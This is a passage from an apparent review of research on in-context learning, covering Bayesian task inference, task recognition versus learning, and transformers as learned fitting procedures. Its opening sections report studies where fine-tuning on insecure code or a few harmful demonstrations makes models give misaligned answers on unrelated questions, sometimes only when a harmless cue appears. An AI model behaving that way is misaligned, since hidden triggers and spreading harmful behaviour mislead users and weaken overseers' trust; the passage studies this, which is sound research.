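Further training on harmless conversations reduced the problem but did not remove it. A model trained first only on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless examples still gave misaligned answers about ten times as often with the coding prompt as without it, although the rate was only 0.41%.

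In conditional misalignment, fine-tuning has already put the bad behaviour into the weights, and the prompt contains only a harmless cue, such as a mention of fishing. The same prompt produces nothing unusual in the original model. In the in-context case, by contrast, the weights never change, and the bad behaviour appears only when the bad examples are in the prompt.

Conditional misalignment appears when the query resembles the fine-tuning data, whereas the in-context results are striking because the query differs in subject from the demonstrations.

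### The deflationary case

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation from training data, and that talk of an evil persona obscures this. They took 822 user prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. Before fine-tuning, they measured the distance between each prompt's hidden state and the average hidden state for the harmful training prompts. They then fine-tuned the model and scored its answers for harmfulness.

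Prompts closer to the training data tended to get more harmful answers. Across 12 combinations of model and training set, the rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Changing the format of the training examples from advice to code, or the reverse, cut the rate of misaligned answers by about half on average.

The correlation overstates how well distance predicts a single answer, because Li and colleagues calculated it from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts. In three of the four training sets, the closest prompts also tended to be the most open-ended, and open-ended prompts leave more room for a harmful answer. The correlation also held for the fourth set, insecure code, where the closest prompts did not tend to be the most open-ended.

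Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found another regularity. They fine-tuned five models to give unsafe or flattering answers in one domain and measured how often the same behaviour appeared in others. The two rates approximately follow

Φ⁻¹(rate in the new domain) = α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate in the training domain)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. If α were −0.5 and β were 0.6, a model that gave unsafe answers 84% of the time in its training domain would do so about 54% of the time in the new one. For each pair of domains, different models and training settings fell close to one line. Predictions for a model left out of the calculation were good for flattery and less reliable for unsafe advice.

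The change can also be easy to reverse. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that about 40 examples of good behaviour were enough to realign a misaligned Qwen model.

The spread of bad behaviour is still real, though these findings make it less mysterious. The findings also concern fine-tuning, and there is little evidence that they extend to demonstrations. Li and colleagues did run one in-context comparison, using harmful answers to eight broad questions as demonstrations. Harmfulness then tended to rise with distance (average correlation +0.43). They take this as evidence that fine-tuning does something other than switch the model to a general evil persona.

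But that comparison did not use narrow demonstrations, and its distances were measured from the insecure code used in fine-tuning, which was not in the prompt. The result therefore does not show whether the effect of narrow demonstrations fades with distance from them.

There is some independent reason to expect fine-tuning and demonstrations to affect behaviour differently. In *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) compared how the two change hidden states. Fine-tuning shifted the hidden states of nearly all inputs in the same direction, while the effect of demonstrations depended more on the input. Their tasks did not include misalignment.

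### Very few demonstrations

Liu, Wang and colleagues also varied the number of demonstrations, using Gemini and a single set of examples for each subject. The table shows the share of coherent answers that were misaligned.

| Demonstrations | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 40.6% | 39.7% | 39.7% | 27.4% | 9.4% | 7.8% |
| False claims | 3.3% | 16.1% | 14.3% | 17.2% | 15.6% | 12.7% |

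Two finance demonstrations had as much effect as eight, which is unexpected if each example adds evidence about a character. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 examples of a personality such as narcissism. Answers matching the personality became more common slowly at first, then quickly, and then levelled off, as that account predicts. But their queries were about the same personality as the examples, so they did not test whether behaviour spreads to unrelated subjects.

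Gemini refused more often when prompts were longer, which may explain the decline in the finance row. Because there was only one set of examples, the effect of the number of demonstrations also can't be separated from the effects of their content and the prompt's length.

The figures for two demonstrations are especially uncertain. Judging by the percentages, each condition had about 60 answers, so 3.3% is probably two answers. Since sets of eight finance examples differed widely in their effect, another pair might have a much smaller effect than this one. The result shows that two demonstrations can be enough to change one susceptible model's behaviour on unrelated questions, but a typical rate for two-shot prompts can't be estimated from it or from the results with 100 or more examples.

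## Demonstrations as evidence about which task is meant

In one of the two main accounts of ICL, demonstrations are evidence about which task a prompt contains. Pretraining exposes a model to many tasks, and each demonstration makes some of them more plausible and others less. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) gives the best-known mathematical version of this idea. On this account, correct demonstrations can lower accuracy because they may be better evidence for the wrong task.

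### Inferring the task

Xie and colleagues begin with pretraining. A Wikipedia biography usually gives a person's name, then a nationality, then an occupation. A model that infers from the opening that a text is a biography can predict the rest of it better, so training favours models that make such inferences. The same ability can work on a prompt:

```
Albert Einstein was German
Mahatma Gandhi was Indian
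Marie Curie was
```

No real biography reads like this, but every line gives a name and then a nationality, so a model that picks up the pattern will continue with "Polish".

Mathematically, each task t starts with a prior probability p(t), which reflects how common the task was in pretraining. The prompt then changes these probabilities according to Bayes' rule:

p(t | prompt) ∝ p(prompt | t) × p(t)

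The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The likelihood, p(prompt | t), is the probability that task t would produce this text, and p(t | prompt) is the task's posterior probability. Finally, the model averages the predictions that the different tasks would make, using the posterior probabilities as weights:

p(answer | prompt) = Σₜ p(answer | prompt, t) × p(t | prompt)

The account concerns the model's predictions. A network could match these formulas without storing a list of tasks or a probability for each.

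Few-shot prompts join demonstrations in ways that ordinary text rarely does. For example, "German" hardly ever comes right before "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues proved that the answers still become as accurate as possible as the number of demonstrations grows, provided that the information each demonstration gives to distinguish the intended task from every other candidate exceeds the error introduced by these unnatural joins. Longer demonstrations help because inputs, as well as labels, carry information about the task.

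The proof assumes that the model has learned the pretraining distribution perfectly, that the intended task occurred in pretraining, and that the demonstrations resemble its pretraining examples. Using Shakespearean reviews to demonstrate how to classify modern ones may violate the last assumption.

Xie and colleagues also trained small networks on artificial documents generated from five tasks. Accuracy rose with more and longer demonstrations. ICL failed when all the pretraining documents came from one task or when the test prompts came from tasks outside the original five. In one version of the data, a few demonstrations gave lower accuracy than none, but accuracy could recover with more demonstrations. The researchers suspect that the unfamiliar structure of a prompt is distracting at first.

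### A two-shot update

In the prompt with two Shakespearean reviews, "The plot doth drag, and all its jests fall flat" is labeled Negative and "Thou wilt love each minute of this film" is labeled Positive. The intended task is to label the sentiment. Suppose the model has also learned a rival task, found mostly in Elizabethan texts, in which "Positive" means that a line addresses the listener. Only the second review does this, with "thou", so both tasks produce the labels in the prompt. The query, "The acting is superb and the ending surprised me", is Positive under the intended task but Negative under the rival task, because it does not address the listener.

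Let the prior be 0.9 for the intended task and 0.1 for the rival, which is odds of 9 to 1. Each Shakespearean demonstration has a likelihood of 0.2 under the intended task and 0.6 under the rival. (The real probability of a whole sentence would be tiny, but only the ratio matters.) Each demonstration therefore multiplies the odds by 0.2/0.6, or one third:

9 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1

The odds are now even, and the probability of the intended task has dropped from 0.9 to 0.5. For two demonstrations in modern English, the likelihoods are reversed, 0.6 and 0.2, so the odds rise to 81 to 1 in favor of the intended task. If each task's own answer to the query has probability 0.95 under that task, the averaged predictions are as follows.

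| Demonstrations | Odds for the intended task | Its probability | Probability of "Positive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 to 1 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Two Shakespearean | 1 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Two modern | 81 to 1 | 0.99 | 0.94 |

Correct labels do not prevent the fall because the likelihood of a demonstration has two factors:

p(x, y | t) = p(x | t) × p(y | x, t)

Both tasks predict the same label here, so the second factor cancels out of the odds, and only the style of the input affects them. A correct label favors the intended task only over tasks that would have predicted a different label.

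If the second demonstration is instead "Thou wilt loathe each minute of this film", labelled "Negative", the prompt is just as Shakespearean, so the style still favours the rival by 3 to 1. But the rival task would have made the label "Positive", so this label favours the intended task by 0.95 to 0.05, or 19 to 1. After both demonstrations, the odds are 19 to 1 in favour of the intended task, a probability of 0.95.

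The query is also evidence. If its modern English favours the intended task by 3 to 1, the probability of that task rises from 0.5 after two Shakespearean demonstrations to 0.75. Without the demonstrations, the same query would have raised it from 0.9 to 0.96, so the demonstrations still leave the intended task less probable.

The contextual evidence shift of Qiu and colleagues is a similar change, but without specified rival tasks. The numbers above are invented, but the role of input style follows from the mathematics. *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) analyses a related case, an ideal predictor for a mixture of numerical tasks that each have their own typical inputs. The predictor gives a task more weight the better it fits the labels and the closer its usual inputs are to those in the prompt. In simulations with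 four tasks that fitted the labels about equally well, tasks with closer inputs got more weight. The simulations used the formula for the ideal predictor, so they confirm a property of Bayesian inference but don't test language models.

In that analysis, the exact centre of each task's inputs is uncertain, so the inputs of further demonstrations in the same style add less and less evidence, and the total levels off. In the simpler calculation above, every demonstration counts in full, and four Shakespearean reviews would reduce the probability of the intended task to 0.1. The two versions therefore give different predictions for long prompts. Hatanpää and colleagues found that accuracy fell as they added mismatched demonstrations, which fits the simpler version better, although the drop may have other causes.

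### Recognising a task or learning one

In the worked example, the model had already learned both tasks before the prompt, and the demonstrations only helped it choose between them. This is called task recognition, whereas task learning would mean acquiring an input-output rule that the model did not already have.

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) tried to measure recognition and learning separately in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, using 16 classification datasets and the GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT model families. To isolate recognition, they gave the demonstrations random labels, so that the prompt showed what the inputs and labels looked like but not which went together. To isolate learning, they removed all wording that hinted at the task and replaced the labels with arbitrary numbers, reassigned for each prompt.

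With random labels, accuracy was above chance even for small models and barely changed with model size or the number of demonstrations. The smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million parameters, beat guessing by about 10 points with eight demonstrations. With arbitrary numbers as labels, small models did poorly, but accuracy rose steeply with model size and the number of demonstrations. With 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with number labels as with the ordinary ones. Pan and colleagues conclude that recognition is possible at every model size and that learning requires a large model.

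Pan and colleagues' definition of recognition is narrow because it excludes any use of the pairing between inputs and labels. The "loathe" demonstration helped because of its pairing, yet it only selected a task the model already knew. They accept that what they call learning might be an advanced form of recognition, in which the model maps the pattern in the demonstrations back to something from pretraining.

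Some evidence suggests that the two abilities are distinct inside the network. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) identifies separate attention heads, the units that carry out attention in parallel, for each ability. Removing the recognition heads made recognition collapse, while removing the learning heads mainly reduced accuracy. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) report in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* that the abilities compete during pretraining, and that stronger competition is associated with worse ICL.

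### New names for old distinctions

Wang, Wang and colleagues dispute that success with arbitrary labels is good evidence of task learning, even though the pretraining data are unlikely to have paired these texts with these numbers. A model could recognise a familiar distinction, such as praise versus criticism, in which only the class names are new, then find a demonstration in the same class as the query and copy its label.

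They tested this with small transformers trained on an artificial task. A linear rule turned each input into a number, the number determined the class, and each prompt used its own set of class labels. Of three models, only the one trained with the widest range of labels could handle labels it had never seen. But when the researchers replaced the linear rule with a quadratic one, which was unfamiliar to the model, it did no better than the others, even though the prompt was very likely to contain the right label.

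In a second experiment, Llama-3-8B had to sort words into ten classes by a random rule applied to 30 of the numbers it uses to represent each word. Its accuracy stayed close to the 10% expected from guessing. It did far better when the prompt repeated the same ten word-label pairs, so it only had to look up the answer.

To check that the sorting task could be learned, Wang, Wang and colleagues successfully trained a small transformer on a version of it. That version had a much smaller vocabulary and represented each word with only 20 numbers, so the comparison is not quite fair. The rule also has no connection to anything a reader would notice about the words. The experiment shows that one 8-billion-parameter model could not learn this very unnatural rule, but leaves open whether larger models can learn new rules that are more natural.

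The same model could use nonsense labels for familiar distinctions. In another test, each sentence could be classified by sentiment, subject or continent, and the labels were always "RqF", "IwZ" and "SdK". With more demonstrations, the model's answers increasingly followed the distinction the demonstrations used. The Bayesian account predicts this result, and the only new rule the model needs is which label goes with which class.

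### When demonstrations outweigh a mismatch

The calculation with two reviews gives no general rule for how many demonstrations a model needs. Tong and colleagues supply one in their October 2026 paper, for prompts whose instructions may be unfamiliar. With N demonstrations and a familiar instruction, they prove that the difference between the model's probability for an answer and the probability under the intended task is at most

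β e^(−αN) + ε

Here α is the evidence that an average demonstration provides against the rival task that is hardest to rule out. β covers whatever does not grow with N, such as the prior and a single instruction, and ε is the gap between the real model and an ideal Bayesian predictor. If α is 0.5, ten more demonstrations shrink the first term by a factor of about 150. More demonstrations do not reduce ε unless the model also gets closer to the ideal predictor. The bound holds only once N is large enough, which can mean more than two demonstrations.

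A mismatch that is the same in every demonstration, such as a repeated misleading instruction, counts as evidence only once. Suppose that writing "×" for addition favours multiplication by 100 to 1, and each correct sum favours addition by 2 to 1. The odds for addition after N demonstrations are 2^N/100. They first exceed 1 to 1 after seven demonstrations and exceed 160 to 1 after 14.

If every demonstration has a different misleading symbol, the misleading effect can grow along with the evidence for the intended task. When each new symbol favours some rival task by 3 to 1, the odds on the intended task shrink by a third with every demonstration. When each symbol favours the rival by only 1.5 to 1, the odds still grow, but slowly. In their March paper, Tong and colleagues described the varying case as a failure to converge because their upper limit on the error did not shrink to zero. But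 an upper limit cannot show that the error itself stays large, and the October paper says only that convergence is not guaranteed in every case.

These results require several assumptions:

- There is a finite number of tasks, and the intended one occurred in pretraining.
- Any two tasks produce demonstrations with different distributions.
- The demonstrations are independent draws from the intended task.
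- An instruction that pretraining never paired with the task has a finite cost.

The guarantee depends heavily on the last assumption. By Bayes' rule, if an instruction has zero probability under the intended task, the task's posterior probability is zero, and no number of demonstrations can raise it. Tong and colleagues avoid this by extending the evidence smoothly from a familiar instruction to the unfamiliar one through the model's word-embedding space. The pretraining data do not determine the result of this extension. The guarantee also applies to a real model only if the model stays close to the extended predictor.

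The extension can be mathematically smooth and still steep. In Qwen3-4B, an open model, the researchers gradually changed the representation of "Perform addition modulo 17" into that of "Perform subtraction modulo 17". The log-probability of the correct sum changed more than five times as fast in the middle half of the path as in the first quarter.

The third assumption matters most for out-of-distribution demonstrations. The theory allows a mismatched instruction but assumes that the demonstrations come from the intended task as it appeared in pretraining, which may not be true of Shakespearean reviews. If each review is stronger evidence for a rival task than for the intended one, as in the worked example, the penalty recurs with every demonstration, and this is closer to the varying mismatch than to the fixed one.

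### Tests with symbols, sports and people

Tong and colleagues compared fixed and varying mismatches in Qwen3-235B, a much larger model from the same family. The query was always the same three-digit addition problem, whose answer is 1345, and it followed 1 to 50 solved sums. The sums used "+" throughout, "×" throughout, or a symbol picked at random for each sum from "×", "/" and "−". Whichever symbol appeared, the answer shown was the correct sum.

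The test measured how much the log-probability of each correct digit changed as the number of demonstrations increased, rather than accuracy. With "+", these changes stayed near zero. With "×", they were large at first and then shrank, while the model's confidence in the correct digits recovered. With varying symbols, confidence stayed low and unstable, with large jumps even with many demonstrations. Qwen3-30B, a smaller model, showed the same pattern with larger jumps.

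The theory predicts this pattern, but it comes from a single addition problem. There is also a simpler possible explanation. With three symbols in use, only about a third of the demonstrations show what any one of them means, so the model has less evidence about each.

Another experiment varied how well the demonstrations identify the task. Tong and colleagues illustrate the idea with two-shot prompts about countries:

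```
Japan → Tokyo, France → Paris, USA → ?
Australia → Sydney, Turkey → Istanbul, USA → ?
```

Tokyo and Paris are each their country's capital and largest city, so the first prompt leaves open whether the answer is Washington or New York. Sydney and Istanbul are not capitals, so the second prompt points to New York. Every demonstration in the first prompt is a correct example of "largest city", but none distinguishes that task from "capital".

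The experiment used two tasks, naming a sport associated with a country and naming a person associated with a company. For each task, the researchers made one pool of ten ambiguous examples and one of ten identifying examples, and tested both on the same queries.

| Task and model | Examples | 2 demonstrations | 4 demonstrations | 8 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports, Qwen3-235B | Ambiguous | 26.5% | 26.7% | 20.2% |
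| Sports, Qwen3-235B | Identifying | 42.1% | 54.2% | 60.2% |
| Sports, Qwen3-30B | Ambiguous | 12.2% | 15.1% | 16.4% |
| Sports, Qwen3-30B | Identifying | 17.6% | 41.0% | 55.9% |
| People, Qwen3-235B | Ambiguous | 71.3% | 70.8% | 64.8% |
| People, Qwen3-235B | Identifying | 94.0% | 93.1% | 84.5% |
| People, Qwen3-30B | Ambiguous | 73.5% | 77.5% | 82.0% |
| People, Qwen3-30B | Identifying | 90.8% | 95.0% | 99.0% |

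Identifying examples gave higher accuracy in all 12 comparisons. In the sports task, the advantage grew with the number of demonstrations, from 16 to 40 points for the larger model, as expected if evidence accumulates. In the people task, it stayed at roughly 17 to 23 points, although the paper describes the gap as generally increasing. The larger model also got worse at naming people with more identifying examples. The account does not predict this decline, since more evidence for the right task should not lower that task's probability.

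### Does the model compute a posterior?

The main objection to the Bayesian account is that a model can fit a Bayesian description without computing anything like a posterior. Two people could both give a coin a 50% chance of landing heads, one believing that it is fair and the other that it has either two heads or two tails. After seeing one flip, they would make different predictions about the next. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) shows that quite different posteriors can produce identical predictions. Comparing a model's predictions with those of a Bayesian formula therefore cannot settle which posterior the model has, if any.

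A stronger form of evidence comes from properties that every Bayesian predictor of a certain kind must have. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tests one of these, the martingale property. Suppose a model is given the results of 50 coin flips and predicts the next one. It then generates ten more results and predicts again with those results added to the prompt. The generated results contain no new information about the coin, so over many repetitions the average prediction should stay the same.

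Falck and colleagues ran such tests on Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with simple artificial data. The property held over short runs of invented data, but in some settings the predictions drifted over longer ones. The models' uncertainty also did not shrink with more data in the way Bayesian learning requires. Falck and colleagues conclude that ICL is not Bayesian.

The test assumes that the order of the data does not matter. Xie and colleagues model documents in which order does matter, and exact Bayesian inference in such a model could also fail the test. Order sensitivity, such as the large effect of reordering that Zhao and colleagues found in GPT-3, is therefore a problem for the simplest version of the account but not for every version. The drawback of this defence is that an account that allows for any kind of order effect is harder to refute.

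Later tests have had mixed results. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with its earlier answers in the prompt. Its average probabilities drifted for about five answers and then settled. The researchers acknowledge that settling is necessary for the martingale property but does not prove it. A model that merely repeated itself would also settle. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (2026) studies transformers trained to choose between options with uncertain rewards. In theory, ideal training would make them Bayesian, but they consistently violated both conditions tested.

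A model may also predict well without being able to say what the task is. *Beyond Prediction* (Liu, Wan and Liu, 2026) tested four models with 24 to 72 billion parameters on a rule about which attributes must be low, medium or high. The models saw 100 or 200 labelled examples, which ruled out every alternative rule of the same kind. They often labelled new cases accurately but could not state the rule correctly, and their statements tended to include irrelevant attributes. Accurate answers are therefore weak evidence that a model has singled out the intended task. The result does not refute the Bayesian account, because the part of the model that writes explanations may not have access to the posterior.

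Defenders can reply that the account is useful as a standard of comparison even if no model meets it exactly. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) takes this approach despite its title, and divides the error of ICL into two parts:

error = gap from the ideal Bayesian predictor + uncertainty that remains for the ideal predictor

The first part is then a quantity to measure, like the ε in Tong and colleagues' bound. In small models, researchers can also look for the posterior itself. Aswadi and colleagues trained a transformer on sequences of coin flips, gave it 32 flips with 5 heads, and had it continue the sequence many times. The share of heads in each long continuation serves as a sample from the model's implicit distribution over the coin's probability of heads. The distribution of these shares closely matched the exact posterior.

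Tong and colleagues measured the gap directly in another experiment. They trained five small transformers to tell whether demonstrations showed addition, subtraction or multiplication of whole numbers from 0 to 16, with results taken modulo 17. The result was wrong in 5% of demonstrations. The table compares the models' error in identifying addition with that of the exact Bayesian calculation, for prompts in which every input could distinguish the three operations.

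| Demonstrations | 1 | 2 | 4 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Bayesian calculation | 4.1% | 0.7% | 0.03% | almost 0% |
| Trained transformers | 49.9% | 34.7% | 18.3% | 0.3% |

The transformers' error falls as demonstrations are added, and it generally falls more slowly in prompts with a smaller share of distinguishing inputs, as the theory predicts. But the transformers need far more evidence than the ideal predictor. With two demonstrations, their error is about fifty times the ideal predictor's, even though they were trained only on this kind of problem.

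## Demonstrations as data for a learned prediction rule

The other main account of ICL treats demonstrations as training data. As a transformer processes a prompt, it uses something like a statistical fitting procedure, learned in pretraining, to derive a rule from the demonstrations and apply it to the query. On this account, a mismatched demonstration can be a problem even if it doesn't favour a rival task, because it may carry no information about the query or be unlike the data the procedure can handle.

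### An example with three weights

Suppose each input is a list of three numbers and its label is a weighted sum of them, written w·x. If the weights are w = (2, −1, 3), the input (1, 1, 0) has the label 2 − 1 + 0 = 1. The prompt does not contain the weights, only two demonstrations and a query:

```
(1, 0, 0) → 2
(0, 1, 0) → −1
(1, 1, 0) → ?
```

One simple way to answer is the rule

ŷ = Σ yᵢ⟨xᵢ, x_q⟩

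where x_q is the query and ⟨xᵢ, x_q⟩ is the inner product, which measures how much the query overlaps with demonstration i. The rule adds up the labels, each multiplied by its overlap. The query overlaps by 1 with both demonstrations, so the answer is 2 × 1 + (−1) × 1 = 1, which is correct.

This rule is the same as one step of gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks. If the estimated weights start at zero, a step of size 1 moves them to Σ yᵢxᵢ = (2, −1, 0). A transformer can do the same calculation because attention adds up information from earlier tokens in proportion to their relevance. According to *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning* (Kwon, Xu and colleagues, 2025), von Oswald and colleagues showed in 2023 that a single layer of linear attention, a simplified form of attention, can perform one step, and that training produces weights close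 to the ones required.

If the query is instead (0, 0, 1), the correct answer is 3, but the rule gives 0 because neither demonstration overlaps with the query. A better algorithm would not help, since the two demonstrations, though correctly labelled, are consistent with any value of the third weight. Least squares, which finds the weights that minimise the squared error on the demonstrations, also gives 0 if it chooses the smallest weights that fit.

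A change of scale causes a different problem. If the demonstration inputs are three times as large, (3, 0, 0) has the label 6 and (0, 3, 0) has the label −3. For the query (1, 1, 0), the fixed rule gives 6 × 3 + (−3) × 3 = 9. Another gradient step of the same size would move the first weight from 18 to −126, even further from the correct value of 2. Least squares adjusts for the scale and still gives 1. How much a mismatch matters therefore depends on which procedure the model has learned.

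### Transformers trained from scratch

Researchers train small transformers from scratch on prompts made of (x, w·x) pairs so that both the pretraining distribution and the true labelling rule are known exactly. Each prompt has its own randomly drawn weights w, so the model has to estimate w from the demonstrations.

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) introduced the standard version in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*. They drew the weights and the 20-coordinate inputs from the same bell curve in every direction. The transformer had 9.5 million parameters and was trained on 32 million sets of weights. Its error was 0.02 after 20 demonstrations and 0.0006 after 40, on a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1. Least squares has zero error from 20 demonstrations onwards. Reusing the best of the 32 million sets of training weights would give an error of about 0.2, so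 memorisation cannot explain the result. The fixed rule, averaged over the demonstrations, was a baseline and did far worse than the transformer.

Garg and colleagues then tested mismatches between the demonstrations and the query. When all the demonstrations shared one pattern of positive and negative coordinates and the query almost always had another, the error was 0.062 after 20 demonstrations and 0.004 after 40. They describe the model as unaffected by the mismatch, although these errors are three to seven times those on ordinary prompts. It is unclear whether the mismatch caused the increase, because demonstrations that all shared one sign pattern were themselves unusual relative to the training prompts.

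When a query was at right angles to all the demonstrations, as in the earlier (0, 0, 1) case, the model predicted a value close to zero, which is the best available answer.

Changes of scale had a larger effect. The table gives the error after 40 demonstrations.

| Multiplied by | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 0.30 | 0.013 | 0.0006 | 0.043 | 0.58 |
| Weights | 0.0012 | 0.0008 | 0.0006 | 0.0016 | 0.0278 |

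With inputs three times as large, the fixed rule would overshoot ninefold and have an error of more than 60. The transformer's error of 0.58 is much lower, but least squares would still be exact. The transformer had learned a rule between the two, which worked best at the scale of its training data.

Ahuja and Lopez-Paz (2023), in *A Closer Look at In-Context Learning under Distribution Shifts*, moved the centre of the inputs instead. They trained models on inputs with ten coordinates centred on 0, then tested them with the coordinates centred on 2, which they called a mild shift, or 4, a severe one. Even the mild shift more than doubles the typical length of an input. The demonstrations and query moved together, so they differed from the pretraining data but not from each other. Transformers got gradually worse under the mild shift and failed under the severe one. A simpler network that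 ignores the order of the demonstrations was erratic even under the mild shift. Performance on ordinary prompts did not predict which models would do better under the shifts.

### Directions missing from pretraining

A fitting procedure can also ignore information that is in the prompt. The best single layer of linear attention uses a corrected version of the fixed rule, which for m demonstrations is

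ŷ = (1/m) Σ yᵢ⟨xᵢ, A x_q⟩

Pretraining fixes the matrix A. Suppose the third weight was zero in every pretraining task. The third coordinate then never affected the output, so the best A discards it. If a prompt contains the demonstration (0, 0, 1) → 3 and the query is also (0, 0, 1), the model still predicts 0, even though the prompt contains the correct answer to that query.

Kwon and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose all the pretraining weights lie in one r-dimensional subspace (a flat slice of the full space), and the test weights lie in a slice tilted away from it by an angle θ. With unlimited demonstrations, the expected squared error is

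r sin²θ + σ²

where σ² is the variance of the noise in the labels. For r = 5 and no noise, the error is 0 at 0°, 1.25 at 30° and 5 at 90°, which is as bad as always answering zero. Additional demonstrations can't reduce it.

If half of the pretraining tasks instead come from one slice and half from another at right angles to it, the error approaches σ² at every angle in between with enough demonstrations, even though no pretraining task came from those angles. In the three-weight example, some pretraining tasks might use only the first two weights and others only the third. Then A keeps all three coordinates, and the model can handle w = (2, −1, 3) although no pretraining task used all three weights. Kwon and colleagues found the same pattern in small GPT-2 models, for both weighted sums and curves. A model trained on one cosine curve failed on mixtures of three, while a model trained on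 each of the three separately handled the mixtures.

For r = 5 and no noise, the theorem guarantees an error below 0.1 only with more than 539 demonstrations. For a model trained and tested on two demonstrations, it guarantees only that the error is at most about 4.2, compared with 5 for always answering zero. These are upper limits, so the real error may be smaller.

*When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* examines how diverse pretraining tasks must be for a transformer to generalize beyond them. Each task was a set of ten weights, represented as a point on a sphere. Twelve transformers each trained on tasks from a cap around one pole, with half-angles ranging from 15° to 180° (the whole sphere), and were then tested on tasks from all over the sphere. Models trained on caps with half-angles below about 120° did well only on tasks inside the cap. Those trained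 on caps of about 120° or more did well everywhere, even near the opposite pole. With noisy labels, the threshold was about 135°.

A 120° cap covers about 94% of the sphere in ten dimensions, so these models generalised from most of the possible tasks to the few that remained. High-dimensional geometry does not fully explain this, because the threshold was also near 120° in three dimensions, where the cap covers 75% of the sphere. Changing the number of layers did not affect the threshold. Pretraining also had to include many distinct tasks, because models trained on only a few could fail on new tasks even inside their own cap.

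These experiments show that a trained transformer can resemble either a Bayesian predictor with a narrow prior or a general fitting procedure, depending on its pretraining. An ideal Bayesian predictor whose prior matched the training cap could never infer weights outside it. Transformers trained on caps of 45° or more did better than this predictor on tasks near the opposite pole, so they had learned something more general than their training distribution. But models trained on narrow caps beat least squares when there were few demonstrations, as a good prior should allow.

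### Fitting the wrong kind of function

The shifts so far changed the weights or the inputs, but the labels were still weighted sums of the inputs. In a more drastic concept shift, the test prompts follow a kind of function that pretraining did not include. Wang and colleagues trained separate GPT-2 models on linear functions, quadratic functions and small neural networks, then tested each model on the kinds of function it had not seen. Given enough demonstrations, each model's error approached the error of a function from its own training class fitted to the demonstrations by gradient descent. For example, a model trained on linear functions fitted the best linear function to quadratic data.

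Longer prompts could increase the error in this situation. When Wang and colleagues tested the linear and quadratic models on unfamiliar functions, the error peaked at 20 demonstrations, the number of input coordinates. Linear regression has the same peak. With as many demonstrations as weights, it can fit every label exactly, but labels from another kind of function may require extreme weights. With more demonstrations, it can't fit every label exactly, and the weights become moderate again. The error then falls, though not to zero, because the model is still fitting the wrong kind of function.

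A fourth model, trained on all three classes, did about as well as the best of the three specialists on square roots, cubics and two other new kinds of function. Wang and colleagues call this a low-test-error preference, since the model seems to use the pretraining function with the lowest error on the data in the prompt. Their ideal predictor has the same preference but also favours tasks with inputs similar to those in the prompt. These two preferences can conflict when the task with the most similar inputs is not the one that best fits the labels.

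### Saturated outputs and narrow attention

A model that has learned a fitting procedure should do equally well when all the labels are ten times larger. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (Naim, Bolte and Asher, 2025) tests this on polynomials of degree 1 to 6. The training inputs and coefficients were random numbers between −1 and 1, and the test coefficients ranged from −σ to σ. The table shows the mean squared error for straight lines. Least squares is exact at every σ, and the last row follows from the ranges of the inputs and coefficients.

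| σ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.000009 | 0.04 | 0.62 | 4.29 | 10.36 | 27.06 |
| Retrained without final normalisation | 0.000004 | 0.025 | 0.63 | 5.11 | 12.18 | 35.98 |
| Always answering zero | 0.44 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 11.1 | 21.8 | 44.4 |

The error rises several thousandfold between σ = 1 and σ = 2, a result Naim and colleagues describe as a cliff. But at σ = 2 the error is still only 2% of the error from always answering zero. That share rises to 16% at σ = 3 and 61% at σ = 10. The demonstrations still help at the largest scale, although the model is clearly not doing least squares.

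One cause is the final normalisation, which rescales the last hidden state to a standard size before the network computes its answer from it. This limits the size of the answer, so beyond some point the predictions stop growing with the correct values. Models retrained without this step had no such limit but did about as badly, so the limit does not hide an otherwise correct calculation.

The second suspect is attention. In this test the demonstrations stayed in the training range and only the query moved outside it, which makes it a shift within the prompt. Naim and colleagues measured the effective number of positions that the query attends to:

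effective context size = 1 / Σ aⱼ²

where aⱼ is the share of attention on position j. If three positions have shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the effective size is 1.85. In the first layer of the straight-line model, the average fell to about 1.8 when queries ranged from −9 to 9, so most of the prompt had little direct influence at that stage. Whether this causes the errors is less certain. Spreading the attention more evenly did not restore accuracy, either in a trained model or in models trained that way from the start.

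Deng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning*, analyse a case in which attention has a simpler job. Each input is one of K fixed vectors at right angles to each other, and the query is always one that also appears among the demonstrations. The model only has to find the match and copy its label. They study a single layer with softmax, the function that turns relevance scores into positive attention shares that add up to 1. The share that goes to the correct vector is

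e^α / (e^α + Σ e^β)

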